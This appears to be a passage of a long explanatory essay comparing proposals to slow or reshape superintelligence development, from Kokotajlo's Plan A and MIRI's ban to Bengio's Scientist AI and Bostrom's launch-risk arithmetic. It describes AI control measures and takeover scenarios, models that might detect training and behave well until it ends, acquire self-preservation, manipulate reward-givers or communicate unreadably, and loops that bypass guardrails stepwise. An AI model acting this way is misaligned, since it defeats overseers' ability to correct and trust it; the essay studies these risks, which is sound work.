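Kokotajlo thinks AI at the level of the best human experts is a good place to stop because it would be weak enough to control but capable enough to transform the economy. Astral Codex Ten describes the controls, which would not contain a superintelligence. The AIs would run in guarded data centres whose connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them, and teams of people and AIs would try to break the defences.

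Researchers first use these AIs to produce others that they can trust to do alignment research honestly. They then put vast numbers of the trusted AIs to work on alignment, hoping to develop a kind of AI whose safety people can prove mathematically. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade without this help. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, Plan A allows the halt to continue.

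Even during the halt, the number of AIs and robots grows so fast that governments limit economic growth to about one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the government pays everyone a dividend. If the economic forecast is roughly right, the plan's supporters can say that it delivers many of the benefits that a slowdown is supposed to sacrifice.

Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent. 80,000 Hours sums up his view of the plan as playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives because every alternative is worse. Hunt and Yampolskiy also use this image, but unlike them, Kokotajlo does not believe that humanity can simply stop playing.

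### Criticisms of Plan A and the replies

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo accepts a criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Plan A begins with an agreement with China, as though the United States could not regulate its own companies until China did the same. Ngo argues that domestic concerns may drive AI policy more strongly than rivalry with China. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its companies first and then ask China to do the same. China would be more likely to take the request seriously, and the United States would have some protection if a breakthrough came during the negotiations.

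Tom Davidson, another critic whose arguments came up in the interview, doubts that the threat to destroy computing power would deter anyone. A country that retaliated would lose its own new data centres and much of its economy, so a rival might break the agreement, betting that no one would retaliate. Kokotajlo replies that destruction should hurt the country that carries it out, so that countries use it only against something they fear more. But he concedes that if one country had a plausible though uncertain argument that its superintelligence would be safe, the others might let it go ahead. He thinks this would still be better than the current path, because it would follow years of slower progress and public scrutiny. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the threat would work. By his own account, the economic cost of carrying out the threat would grow every year, which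 would make it less believable.

Davidson would prefer to restrict new data centres and let companies keep improving their algorithms. If the agreement collapsed, countries would need time to build the computing power for a race. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version too, but gives three reasons for preferring his own. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm. New methods are more likely than additional chips to break existing alignment techniques. And a safe design might need ten times as much computing power, which would be easier to supply if countries had kept building data centres.

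Kokotajlo thinks that publishing almost all AI research is probably the part of Plan A least likely to happen. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would be enough. He disagrees because auditors who visit once a month could miss something, or a company could persuade them that dangerous work was harmless. If the records are public, rival companies and foreign governments can also look for problems. His team has run about ten role-playing exercises that began with countries wanting something like Plan A, and these went better on average than its other exercises. In roughly two that went badly, governments restricted computing power without making research transparent, and researchers made little progress on alignment. A new government then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. These exercises are weak evidence because there were few of them and a player decides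 whether the AIs are aligned.

The host of the interview, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether Plan A would help a president who wanted to become a dictator, since it gives governments a say over which AI is safe. Kokotajlo answered that a dictator would need AI far better than anyone else's, or AI with secret loyalties. He argued that slower progress lets others catch up and that open research makes secret loyalties harder to hide. He also rejected the claim that Plan A creates a global regulator, because each country regulates its own companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a government might take over the AI companies if it believed superintelligence was close, a possibility the scenario does not explore. The omission matters because Plan A relies on many companies in several countries having comparable AI.

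The final handover of power depends on AIs being good at difficult philosophical questions as well as technical ones. In the Alignment Forum discussion *ai 2040 plan a*, one of the plan's authors agreed that this might not happen by default and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The author hopes many people will make progress on it during the years with human-level AI.

### An open-ended global ban

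Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Since they expect any superintelligence built with methods like today's to kill everyone, they would see little use in an extra year or two unless it led to a longer delay. MIRI, where both work, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit both training above a fixed amount of computation and research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

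Inspectors would need to know where AI chips were and whether anyone was using them for forbidden training. They would also have to monitor research, which is harder because people can develop a new algorithm without a large data centre. Plan A requires researchers to publish such work, whereas MIRI's draft would stop them from doing the research.

MIRI's proposed ban is not meant to be permanent, but it has no end date. It would last until people could develop AI further without risking extinction or the other catastrophes the ban is meant to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect ordinary progress with present methods to achieve this, and they place some hope in enhancing human intelligence during the ban. Somebody would have to decide when the condition had been met, and the restrictions on research might delay that point.

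Kokotajlo calls a shutdown of this sort "Plan S". In the version his team considers, existing models remain available, and he expects even these to transform society over the following twenty years about as much as the internet did. He objects mainly that the agreement would eventually collapse and the race would resume at full speed. He also worries that a secret project could overtake countries that had stopped completely, and does not want to lose the benefits of human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten points to arms-control treaties that lapsed and argues for finishing within a decade or two.

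Supporters of a ban can reply that Kokotajlo is too pessimistic about cooperation, and he accepts that he might be. He says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that countries could keep such an agreement for decades. The other main disagreement is whether AI as capable as the best human experts would be safe to use and honest enough to help solve alignment. If it would, stopping today would mean giving up extremely useful help with that research. If not, Plan A would take the world much closer to superintelligence before stopping, and would then need an open-ended halt of its own.

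The table compares the proposals by duration, enforcer, exit condition and stated aim.

| Route | Duration | Enforcer | What ends it | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No delay requested yet | None yet | Not applicable | Develop the tools for pacing |
| Amodei's September essay | An extra year or two | Companies with embedded evaluators, then governments | The extra time runs out | Gain time without giving up AI's benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers |
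| Temporary pause | Until better rules are ready | US government | Rules that allow training to resume | Stop capability gains as a stopgap |
| Minimum shares | No fixed end | US government, with auditors | The government changes the shares or adopts a risk cap | Slow capability research and increase safety research |
| Nine-month lag | Nine months for each model | US government, with auditors | Each model becomes old enough to use in research | Slow AI research most when AI contributes most to it |
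| Risk cap | No fixed end, but a year or so of delay if China does not join | US government, with independent assessors | A company may advance whenever its assessed risk is below the limit | Reduce the risk of catastrophe directly |
| Plan A | Superintelligence delayed from 2030 to 2040, or longer | The United States and China, each inspecting the other | Confidence that AI is aligned | Solve alignment and spread AI's benefits and power |
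| MIRI's global ban | Open-ended | A coalition led by the United States and China | Development can continue without the risk of extinction | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build |

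## Routes that change what is built

Plan A delays superintelligence but still aims for it, and the rules for American companies would let them keep building the same kind of AI more slowly. Other researchers want to build something different. Most of their proposals remove the system's ability to pursue goals by itself, because an AI without goals has no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. Two older ideas would instead improve or copy human minds before anyone attempts superintelligence.

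### How a tool becomes an agent

Any system that gives good advice can become an agent if someone connects it to a program that acts on the advice. For example, a programmer could write a short script that asks a question-answering system how to raise a company's profits, carries out the first step of the answer, reports the result and asks what to do next. The system still only answers questions, but together with the script it pursues that goal for as long as someone pays for the computing.

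OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that same month a developer published Auto-GPT, a program that ran the model in a loop like this. Auto-GPT often got stuck because GPT-4 was poor at long plans, but the loop had taken little effort to build.

A design can pass this test if the combined system stays safe, or if the connection is too difficult for almost anyone to make. Otherwise, its safety depends on someone enforcing rules against making the connection.

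### Caps on computation, and tools that lack one property

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the most dangerous AI systems are those that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He calls systems that lack at least one of these properties "tool AI", and he wants companies to build them instead of AGI. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, while AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human but is useless for other tasks. Aguirre thinks people could not control a superintelligence, and that even an AGI they did control could start a war or concentrate power in a few companies. He published an earlier version of the argument in 2023 as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*.

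He would cap computation to rule out superintelligence. No AI could use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in training or run at more than 10^20 operations per second. No existing model had reached the training cap when he wrote. A data centre working at the speed limit would use up the training allowance in about 116 days. The training total would include the computation behind any other model whose outputs went into the training data, so a company couldn't train a huge model, teach a small one to copy it, and declare only the small one's computation.

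*Keep the Future Human* also gives an example of how the caps could come into force. In it, the US government first asks companies to stop any training run that would exceed the limit. Within a year, it requires them to register every run above 10^25 operations, and requires chip makers to build hardware that needs regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep working in large clusters. The United States, China and other chip-making countries then set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to raise or lower the cap.

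The agency would probably have to lower the cap often. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved at the same rate, what takes 10^27 operations today would take about 10^25 in five years. To hold capability steady, the agency would have to ban training runs that only have to be registered under the original scheme. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and might eventually stop mattering, but he regards them as a way to gain time and control.

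He also accepts that a cap is unlikely to prevent AGI unless it is quite low, so he relies on liability and licensing for that. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if no one had been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive, small or demonstrably safe. A system with two of the properties would need an approved safety case before release, and one with all three would also need approval before training.

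The loop is a problem for the "passive" category. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy sensibly includes systems that people can easily make autonomous. But a short script can do that to almost any AI that is both general and expert, so most of the clever, passive question-answerers he hopes to keep would fall into his most restricted licensing tier. He lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, which is defensible only because Auto-GPT worked badly. In a footnote he concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an agent, and he suggests training models that plan poorly or that avoid questions about what to do. A user could get around the first by putting the planning into the script, and around the second by asking what a competent manager would probably do next. This route therefore fails the test without outside enforcement,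 but Aguirre designed it to rely on enforcement.

Aguirre thinks that people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at tools, although he admits that cures for diseases would take longer. His best evidence is that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. This is a good argument for well-defined scientific problems, but a weaker one for work that draws on many kinds of knowledge. He points out that self-driving cars have been difficult because even this narrow task demands a broad understanding of the world.

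### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that advanced AI had to be an agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes AI research as work divided among people and programs. Their tasks include collecting data, proposing designs, training models and testing them. As AI takes over more of these tasks, research speeds up and produces a growing range of services, including some that develop new services. AI can therefore improve AI very quickly without any single system rewriting itself. Each service has a limited task, a budget and a deadline, and stops when the task is done.

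Eric Drexler's proposal for comprehensive AI services aims to avoid building a single superintelligent agent with its own long-term plans. In theory, it gives up very little capability, because services could eventually perform any task at a superhuman level. But customers could no longer hand over an open-ended job, such as running a company for ten years without supervision.

But someone could easily make an agent from such services by combining ones that plan, carry out plans and monitor results, and giving them a standing order. Drexler did not deny this, but argued that a world already equipped with superhuman services would be in a good position to detect and contain a dangerous agent. For this to work, the defenders need services at least as good as the attacker's, and need to use them in time. Competition alone would not ensure that, so his route also depends on somebody policing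 it.

Aguirre cites Drexler's model as a way to build systems that are powerful as a whole but made of parts people can inspect. This is an advantage over one opaque network, as long as the parts communicate in a form that people can follow. Aguirre notes that AI components could communicate more efficiently in ways people find harder to read, and says developers should put human understanding first.

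### Scientist AI

AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to change training so that models don't acquire goals. Companies first train their models to imitate human writing, then reward them for answers that people like. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages can produce unwanted goals. A model may copy the human drive for self-preservation, or learn to manipulate whoever gives the reward. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and explain why.

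In the Scientist AI proposal, dangerous agency has three ingredients: intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, can act only by giving probabilities, and has no goals if training works as intended. It also keeps no memory between questions. It considers many possible explanations of the evidence and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. If one plausible explanation implies that an action is harmful and another implies that it is safe, the estimate of harm reflects both.

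*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training in more detail. Software first rewrites the training data so that a website's statement "vaccines are dangerous" becomes "this website claimed that vaccines are dangerous". The predictor has to explain why somebody made the claim, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true. This lets it learn from human writing without learning to repeat what people say. The other main rule is that nobody may reward or select a predictor based on what happens in the world after it answers. The predictor may predict the effects of its own answers, but its training never favors an answer for having those effects.

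Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. A dangerous one, in this argument, is one whose use would raise the odds of some specified harm above a set limit, even with a safety filter in place. To do that, it would have to underestimate the danger consistently across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Untrained predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If both are small, the result is reassuring.

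They illustrate R with a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm might require the predictor that checks its replies to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that the figures are only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the mistakes of a predictor with a hidden aim would not be independent, because the aim would cause all of them.

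This makes the argument depend mostly on C. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in the training points towards harm. That is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. Training searches for networks with abilities that random networks almost never have, so C could in principle be huge. If R were 10^−20,000 and C were 10^19,998, the bound would be 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly, and that experiments could show that R is too large but could not, on their own, show that it is small enough.

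There is also no working Scientist AI to test yet. The 2026 paper specifies what the data-rewriting software must achieve but does not supply that software, and it leaves the experiments to future work. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

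LawZero has published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could learn to identify the sentence, often perfectly. One of the two kinds of disturbance tested switches off parts of the network at random, which developers also do during training. The researchers therefore raise the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained. A model with a hidden aim could then behave well until training ended.

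### Scientist AI in the loop

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, has other software do it, and feeds the results into the next question. This loop supplies the goal, the means to act and the memory that the design left out.

If the safety argument is right, the resulting agent would still differ from one built on today's models. The predictor would have no hidden aim, and the agent's goal would be whatever the user had typed, which an auditor could read. This would make the AI less likely to deceive people, but it would not prevent misuse by a user with bad intentions. It may not eliminate misalignment either. The 2025 paper warns that a system asked for plans may come to favour useful intermediate aims, such as gaining power or protecting itself, even though nobody rewarded it for them.

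Their defence is to use the predictor a second time, as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much releasing it would raise the odds of harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds it if the increase is too large. A loop can defeat this by dividing a harmful project into many steps that each look acceptable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk, and they treat the safety of the whole sequence as a further condition that developers would have to check or assume. Anyone who controls the software could also remove the guardrail. The 2025 paper concludes that these risks need laws and treaties as well as technical measures, so by its proponents' own account Scientist AI does not pass the test on its own.

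*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes larger agentic systems built on the predictor as a direction of LawZero's current research, but one that the present safety argument does not cover. An agent built by people who want to keep the guardrail is probably safer than one built by people who don't, but it still reintroduces the autonomy that this route began by removing.

### Guaranteed safe AI

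In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, accept that people will want AI to act, and ask for proof that its actions stay within limits. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world the AI will affect, a specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability that the AI violates the specification. For a system that controls a power grid, the model would describe how the grid responds to changes in supply, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per year.

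Formal verification is meant to remove the danger of relying on tests, which sample only some of the situations an AI will meet and which a deceptive AI might recognise. But developers would have to limit the AI to areas that someone can model well, and do a great deal of extra work. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took its developers roughly twenty person-years. Aguirre says such proofs work today for quite short programs and simple properties, and hopes that proof-writing AI will extend them to much larger programs.

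Making proofs easier to produce would not make the world model correct. If the model of the grid leaves out the engineers, the AI could persuade one of them to disable a safety system, and the proof would still be valid. Bengio's method of weighing many explanations might help, because it does not rely on one model being right. But for AI that talks to people and acts freely on the internet, a model would have to cover human behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one that could support a proof.

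Of the proposals that restrict AI, this one best handles the loop of acting, observing the result and acting again, because the proof can include it. Engineers already prove properties of controllers that work this way. But the guarantee applies only to the AI together with the safeguards in the proof. Someone who copies the AI and runs it without those safeguards has an ordinary agent with no guarantee, so this route also needs outside enforcement against people who don't want them.

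### The competitiveness objection

All these proposals face the objection that AI that acts by itself will outcompete AI that does not, because having a person approve each step is slow and expensive. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) also argues that agents should become more intelligent as well as more useful, because they will learn more by choosing their own data, experiments and calculations. If he is right, a company that stays with tools will fall behind even in giving advice.

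Aguirre replies that governments can change what is profitable to build. Liability would make uncontrollable systems expensive, and caps on computation would make it worthwhile to put more engineering into modular ones. He tells governments that fear losing a race that AGI would take power from whichever country built it, so the race only decides "which nation superintelligence gets first". He proposes a national programme on the scale of Apollo to build secure and controllable AI instead. This will persuade a government that shares his view that it could not control AGI, but one that expects to control its AGI would see his proposal as a way to lose the race.

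Drexler expected specialised services to win because they would do each job more efficiently and be easier to test. This has not happened so far. General models now do many jobs that once needed separate systems, and leading companies have turned to building agents.

Those on Dalrymple and colleagues' side reply that a guarantee can itself be a commercial advantage, since the operator of a power grid may refuse any AI that comes without one. This argument makes sense where failures are expensive and the environment is well understood, but the maker of a general office assistant has little reason to wait for a proof.

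LawZero argues that accuracy and safety support each other. But a customer who wants a job done may still prefer a less accurate system that does it. For now LawZero avoids competing with such systems by aiming to supply a guardrail for other companies' models. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, a team member says a rival to ChatGPT or Claude would come "maybe at the end". The guardrail plan is commercially sensible, but it makes Scientist AI an addition to the current path, since the companies would go on building the agents it was meant to replace. And because the 2025 paper requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, LawZero or its partners would still have to keep up with the frontier.

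### Whole brain emulation first

People could copy an existing mind instead of designing a new kind. To emulate a brain, researchers would preserve it, scan it in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons in software, and run the result on a computer. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers whether the world should try to do this before it builds other advanced AI. An emulation would start with human motives, which are flawed but familiar, and might be easier to understand than an artificial system. It could also help people prepare for superintelligence.

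Emulating a human brain would take a long time. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. In 2025 another group published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and an emulation also needs to reproduce how each of them behaves.

Bostrom gives two reasons for caution about emulation. First, partial success could be worse than none. Researchers might learn enough about the brain to build AI inspired by it before they could copy a whole person. This AI would lack the human motives that made emulation attractive, and might be harder to understand than AI designed from first principles. Second, someone would probably still build superintelligence after emulation, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

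Some invented figures show how these combine. Suppose the direct route to superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while going through emulation carries an 8 percent risk at the first transition and, because emulations help, a reduced risk of 12 percent at the second. The total risk through emulation is 1 − 0.92 × 0.88, or about 19 percent, which is barely lower. If a failed attempt at emulation would lead to brain-inspired AI with a 30 percent risk, a 9 percent chance of that happening is enough to make the direct route safer. Emulation would be the much safer route if it made the second transition much safer, so the case for it depends on how much emulations would help at that stage.

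Since 2014, AI has advanced rapidly without detailed maps of the brain, so brain research now seems less likely to produce dangerous AI first. For the same reason, emulation has little chance of arriving first unless governments hold AI back. Its supporters can answer the competitiveness objection by arguing that a worker employers could copy and run at high speed would be enormously valuable, but this advantage only helps once emulation works.

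An emulation is an agent from the start, so the loop adds nothing. Its owner could run thousands of copies, speed them up, or edit their motives to make them more obedient. Enough editing would erase the familiar human mind that justified the project, and preventing that would again require outside rules.

### Enhanced researchers first

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making people more intelligent, through genetic or other means, so that better researchers can work on alignment. This responds to the fear that the problem is too hard for people of present ability and that they will not recognise a false solution. The approach does not depend on any AI being trustworthy, but it takes time, and people would have to forgo advanced AI while they wait.

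To raise human intelligence genetically, scientists can so far do little more than select embryos. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that choosing the best of ten would add about 11.5 IQ points, given genetic predictors much better than those available. With the predictors of 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 points in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. Larger gains would need either gene editing on a scale nobody has shown to be safe or several generations of laboratory selection using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Growing eggs and sperm this way works in mice but not yet in people. Some enthusiasts hope to edit the genes of adults, which would avoid waiting about two decades for children to grow up, but nobody has shown that this would make an adult more intelligent.

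Enhanced people could also use their abilities to build dangerous AI sooner, since a higher IQ doesn't make someone choose to work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that enhancement could win a race against AI companies. They answer the competitiveness objection by proposing a global ban to stop the race first. A child conceived with the best available methods in 2027 would be ready to start research around 2050, ten years after Plan A expects superintelligence. The ban would have to last at least until the first of these researchers could begin work.

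## What waiting costs, and to whom

If a ban began in 2027 and lasted until genetically enhanced researchers could start work around 2050, more than 1.4 billion people would die in the meantime, at the present rate of about 170,000 deaths a day. Superintelligence might have saved some of them if it had arrived sooner. How much their deaths weigh against the danger of building it too early depends on whether we count only people alive today or everyone who might ever live.

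### Counting all future lives

The impersonal view counts the value of all future lives, including those whose existence depends on the choice. On this view, delay at first appears to be a huge loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10^13 stars. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could get 10^42 computer operations per second from the resources around each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The supercluster could then support about 10^38 simulated people at a time, so each century of delay loses about that many lives, or 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also assumed ten billion biological humans around each star, which gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives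 per second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to call for the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Suppose a settled supercluster would remain valuable for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that time, so it would be justified if it raised the chance of ever settling the supercluster by at least one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a delay of twenty years is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by two chances in a hundred million.

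According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase for the loss if humanity never expands into space, although Bostrom's paper used it for the loss from expanding late.

Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, and that a life doesn't count for less because it comes later or because many other people exist. He says the loss from delay would still be enormous if later lives were discounted somewhat. But the comparison between delay and risk is much more sensitive to discounting. If people valued the future 1 percent less for each year it was postponed, raising the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent would justify a delay of only about fifteen months. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting because it values a person's life less merely for coming later. The argument supports only delays that lower the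 risk, and a permanent delay would lose the future it was meant to protect.

### Counting people who already exist

The person-affecting view, as used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. One reason to leave out future people is that a policy that changes the pace of technology also changes when couples meet and conceive, so different children will be born on each route. A child born in 2060 on the slow route can't complain of having missed the fast one, because that child would never have existed on the fast route. Bostrom made this point in a 2003 footnote.

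If only existing people count, extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. Bostrom estimated the loss at about 40 years for each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He thought this a very large disaster, but comparable with poverty, hunger and disease. He also argued that some of those people might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, especially if someone found a way to reverse ageing, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 percent. Anyone who counts only existing people therefore has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people will die of old age before the technology arrives.

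Bostrom's 2026 working paper quantifies the argument he sketched in 2003. Häggström writes that the paper still came as "a bit of a shock" to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

### The 97 percent threshold

The working paper begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at about 0.07 percent a year, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

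Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. A person's expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, compared with 40 years without one. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

The general formula uses death rates. Let m0 be the chance of dying each year without superintelligence, and m1 the chance of dying each year after a successful launch. Someone who faces a constant death rate m can expect to live 1/m years. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. Never launching gives q0/m0 quality-adjusted years, and launching gives (1 − x) × q1/m1, so launching is better if

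x < 1 − (q0 m1)/(q1 m0).

In Bostrom's example, m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. The forum version of the paper also gives results for a much smaller success, which adds only 20 years and raises remaining life expectancy to 60 years. The table shows the highest risk at which launching still does at least as well as never launching.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
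|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These are break-even points, and Bostrom does not recommend taking such risks. At a risk of 97.1 percent, launching and never launching both give an expected 40 years of life. But launching gives a one-in-35 chance of about 1,400 years and otherwise immediate death, and few people would consider that gamble as good as an ordinary life. When a reader in the forum discussion called the 97 percent risk acceptable, Bostrom replied that this could be highly misleading, because the model covers only whether launching raises life expectancy and leaves out much that matters. The model also omits the option of launching later at lower risk, which his other models include.

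The 97 percent figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life centuries from now as much as next year. Bostrom's later models drop this assumption. At his middle discount rate of 3 percent a year, the break-even risk in the launch-or-never choice falls from 97 to 44 percent if life is equally good afterwards, or to 72 percent if it is twice as good. He also allows for people valuing each additional year less as their lives get longer, pointing out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. By itself, this adjustment would lower the break-even risk only from 97 to about 93 percent, using the value he takes from health economics.

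The threshold applies to the probability that AI kills everyone. Bostrom says the tolerable probability of misalignment could be even higher, since a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive. But his formula does not account for survivors whose lives are worse than death, such as people held in permanent servitude.

### The old, the sick and the poor

If the only options were to develop advanced AI now or never, age would make little difference. A person with five years left to live would break even at a risk of 99.6 percent, and a child with seventy years left would break even at 95 percent. Their interests conflict over how long to wait.

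Suppose that launching advanced AI today carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, while launching it in twenty years would be safe. An 80-year-old has a 50 percent chance of benefiting from an immediate launch but, say, only a 10 percent chance of living long enough to benefit from the later one, so they should prefer to launch now even though waiting would remove the danger. A ten-year-old with a 98 percent chance of reaching 30 does far better by waiting. A fatally ill person of any age has the same reason to hurry as the 80-year-old.

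Bostrom adds that poor and miserable people could rationally accept more risk than comfortable ones, because they have less to lose and more to gain. In the formula, their q0 is low compared with q1. He then considers giving extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, as many theories of social welfare do. This shortens the preferred wait, because the worst-off tend to want an early launch. Bostrom also notes that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations, so the difference in age does not make poverty a reason for a longer wait.

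The argument about the poor assumes that they would get the treatment, and a reader asked why everyone should expect a longer life. A person with only a one-in-ten chance of getting the 1,400 years, who would otherwise live the usual 40, breaks even at a 77 percent risk of a failed launch. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the break-even risk is 25 percent. A failed launch would kill rich and poor alike, while a successful one might mainly benefit those who could pay, so a guarantee of access could matter more to poor people than speed. Bostrom recognises that some countries and individuals could gain more than others, but leaves this outside the paper's scope.

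How much extra weight the old should get depends on how we measure whether a lifespan is unfortunate. The old are worse off if we count the years people have left, which favours faster development, but the young are worse off if we count the years already lived. Bostrom rejects the second measure with the example of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doesn't think the younger patient has a stronger claim to it. He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which in rich countries also tends to favour the old, because young people there can expect to live longer thanks to decades of medical progress.

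On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, and further years add little. He accepts that this view would make the best wait significantly longer, because the old would have little to gain from an early launch while the young could lose most of a normal life. He thinks the view is mistaken because people associate old age with illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that a government should give a 90-year-old's next decade the same priority as a child's chance of growing up.

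### Whether the extra years would come

The high thresholds depend on radical life extension, which nobody has achieved. Bostrom can reply that the threshold is still 33 percent for a gain of only 20 years. He also considers 1,400 years a conservative estimate, because superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing, or let people copy their minds into computers.

But even 20 years is a large gain for the average person now alive. If the average gain were two years, with no improvement in quality of life, the threshold would be under 5 percent. The treatments would also have to arrive quickly to help old people. Bostrom expects medical advances from AI just short of AGI to spread slowly, because they need clinical trials and then time to reach the whole world. Some of that delay could remain even after superintelligence arrives.

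Ordinary longevity research might also deliver long lives without superintelligence. If it has a probability r of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years, never launching gives them 40 + 1,360r expected years, and the break-even risk becomes about 97 × (1 − r) percent. A 10 percent chance of success lowers the break-even risk to 87 percent, and a 50 percent chance lowers it to 49 percent. So longevity research has to be quite promising before it changes the choice between launching and never launching.

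Medicine that slows aging could extend how long it makes sense to wait for AGI. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to launch AGI in fifty years, because most people could expect to live that long. Waiting those fifty years would add no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does today.

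Readers complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, since he says a breakthrough could push the best date back considerably. He replied in the forum, without giving figures, that progress had been slow and that the risk of civilisation being destroyed before superintelligence arrives also accumulates. He also discussed cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone uses them.

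### Descendants and the survival of humanity

Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation counts existing people's well-being but not most of their preferences. Many existing people care about what happens after their own deaths. Häggström, for example, cares about future generations, and the calculation gives that no weight.

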